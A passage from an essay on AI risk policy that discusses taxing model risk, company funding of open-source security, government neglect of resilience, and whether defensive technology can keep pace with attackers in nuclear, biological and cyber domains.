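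Such a tax would be much harder to set than a carbon tax, because nobody can measure the risk as they can a ton of carbon. If the estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the right tax could be anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion. Nielsen adds that models can have large benefits for people who don't pay for them, and that anonymous groups with no money may release harmful models. One advantage of a tax over liability is that the government collects it before the catastrophe. A company that caused $10 trillion of damage could never pay for it afterwards.

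For now, private companies pay for some of the defense. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model use to Project Glasswing and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It also scans open-source projects for free. Most of this support goes to finding flaws, but given the backlog, money for checking and repairing them would probably do more good.

Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that governments neglect resilience because it takes years of legislation, spending and cooperation among many agencies. By contrast, a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. Preparation also gets little credit when it works, because voters don't notice an epidemic that was prevented.

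### When attack keeps the advantage

Bostrom's main objection is that some defenses may never arrive. Differential technological development can't fix a vulnerability if protection is much harder to invent than the weapon, or if attackers keep their advantage even when both technologies are as good as they can be. In the example, D would be infinite, and delay would only postpone the danger.

Nuclear weapons are the best evidence for his concern. Eighty years after Hiroshima, no country can reliably protect its cities from a large missile attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that enough investment eventually favors the defender in missile defense, though they think it may in defense against drone swarms. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may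 increase it. Treatments can also be harder to design than toxins. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very good protein-design model might not find a treatment for a toxin that a weaker model had helped create.

Some evidence suggests that defenses can keep pace. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, which had killed people for thousands of years, although nobody was redesigning the virus to defeat the vaccine, as an attacker might. Physical barriers are harder to design around than vaccines. Someone can alter a virus so that antibodies no longer recognize it, but an airborne virus still has to travel in particles that a good filter catches. In software, defenders can win in principle if they find flaws faster than programmers create new ones.

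*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side has the advantage is not very useful, because the goal is to help defenders either way. That makes sense for someone choosing what to fund this year. But the answer matters for Bostrom's remedies, because if attackers had a lasting advantage, the only option left would be to stop them in advance. Even a defense that stops 90% of attacks may not be enough. In the worked example, it would reduce the risk to 0.1% a month, which still adds up to 11% over ten years.

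Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would be even harder to defend against, because no filter or software patch can stop a nuclear explosion, and abandoning cities could itself wreck the economy.
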